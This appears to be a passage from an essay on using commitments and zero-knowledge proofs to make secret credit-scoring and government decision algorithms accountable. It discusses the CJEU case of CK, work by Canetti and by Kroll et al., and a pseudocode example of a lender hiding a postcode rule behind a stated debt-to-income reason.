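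The Advocate General, in his opinion published on BAILII, expected such conflicts to be uncommon, since an explanation in plain words seldom needs to reveal an algorithm. He thought they could still arise when a person wants to check the explanation's accuracy. CK had good reason to check hers, because the score the agency sent her showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court feared that any company could supply false information if nobody could verify it.

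A proof could help the authority check at this stage that it has received the model the agency actually used. If the agency had published a commitment to its model in advance, and had committed to CK's profile when it sent the profile to the phone operator, the authority could compare both commitments with what the agency handed over. The flattering score that CK received would not have matched what the agency had committed to.

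A proof could also protect other people's data. The court's expert wanted CK to see a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could test the agency's account. A zero-knowledge proof could show that one formula had produced all those scores without revealing whose they were. The CJEU prefers, where possible, ways of communicating information that do not infringe other people's rights, and such a proof would arguably qualify. If the authority let CK see only a summary of the model, a proof could show her that the summary was true.

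The proof could not replace the protected information, because the judgment requires the company to provide the information itself. An authority can hardly weigh a secret against CK's interests without knowing what the secret is. According to Mondaq's commentary, the ruling is likely to put a further burden on authorities and raise questions about when and how companies should consult them. Proofs might speed up the checking, but people would still have to weigh the competing interests.

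In the abstract of a talk at Aarhus University, the cryptographer Ran Canetti argues more ambitiously that the law balances harms because it assumes it cannot honour everyone's rights, and that zero-knowledge proofs make it possible to honour them all. This works when someone wants to verify a fact about a hidden model, such as whether it uses her sex, but not when the secret is the reason she was refused, because telling her the reason would reveal it.

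Canetti also helped to build a prototype for criminal trials, where the police may want to hide their investigative software and the defendant has a right to examine it. In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022) show that one can prove claims about such software without revealing it, and suggest that the method may extend to other legal disputes. They also consider how the existence of such a tool might affect cases where nobody uses it. For instance, a court might be less willing to accept a credit agency's claim that it can't demonstrate anything without exposing its model.

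### Certificates that protect the wrong party

A proof of regularity can make a bad rule look respectable. Robodebt applied the same unlawful income averaging to everyone it covered, so each demand for money could have carried a valid proof that the rule had been followed. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further, proposing proofs that would let citizens confirm that a government follows its rules on access to encrypted data, even when those rules are secret.

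Kroll and colleagues have a partial reply, because the commitment preserves evidence. A lender facing a lawsuit can't secretly replace a discriminatory program with a neutral one, and the court can compel it to reveal the original program. But someone has to sue first, and an applicant who holds only a certificate of regularity has little to base a lawsuit on. Reasons give her that basis, because if the letters sent to people like her show a suspicious pattern, she can take it to a lawyer, who can then ask for the program.

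She also can't read the proof, so she has to trust an expert or an institution. This is only a modest objection, because checking takes seconds, a consumer organisation could offer it on a website, and she would probably need expert help to contest a refusal anyway. It is stronger where the proof goes only to a regulator, because a certificate doesn't protect her if no official examines it, and US agencies have cut back their enforcement of credit law. A letter that shows her the 47% helps her even if no regulator acts.

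The most serious worry is that certificates will replace reasons. *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, a proposal from the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, suggests that an explanation may be valuable when a fairly simple algorithm makes an important decision. For complex algorithms, its suggestions include proof of procedural regularity and error analysis. The proposal also calls for as much explainability as possible for highly consequential decisions. But a legislature that adopted the rest of the proposal without this condition would let lenders avoid explaining a refusal by using a more complicated model.

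### Proving that the stated reason is the true one

A proof can instead support the reasons in a letter. The lender's committed program could output the reason together with the refusal, so the zero-knowledge proof would cover both. If an employee or a language model then put a kinder reason in the letter, that reason would not match the one covered by the proof.

This is not quite enough, because the program itself could be dishonest:

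```
if postcode in LIST:  refuse, "debt-to-income ratio"
if dti > 0.43:        refuse, "debt-to-income ratio"
```

If our applicant lives in a listed postcode, the program rejects her at its first line, and the letter gives her ratio as the reason. The program did output that reason, so the proof is valid. The lender could even prove that she would have received the same answer in any other postcode, since the program would have rejected her there at its second line.

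To rule out this trick, the lender has to prove something about every possible applicant, such as that the program never gives this reason to anyone whose ratio is 43% or less. It can't prove that about this program, because an applicant with a ratio of 30% in a listed postcode gets the same letter. The lender should also prove that the postcode never affects the result. Otherwise, it could restore the first line with a condition that limits it to applicants above 43%. Kroll and colleagues' method allows such proofs about the whole hidden policy, not just one run of it.

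The applicant would then receive an ordinary letter giving her ratio and the limit, with the proof attached for a regulator or a consumer organisation to check. The lender would have to disclose R1 but could keep the rest of its program secret unless the law required more. EU law may require more if she asks what would have led to an approval. The ratio would still come from the lender's file, so she would need to check it.
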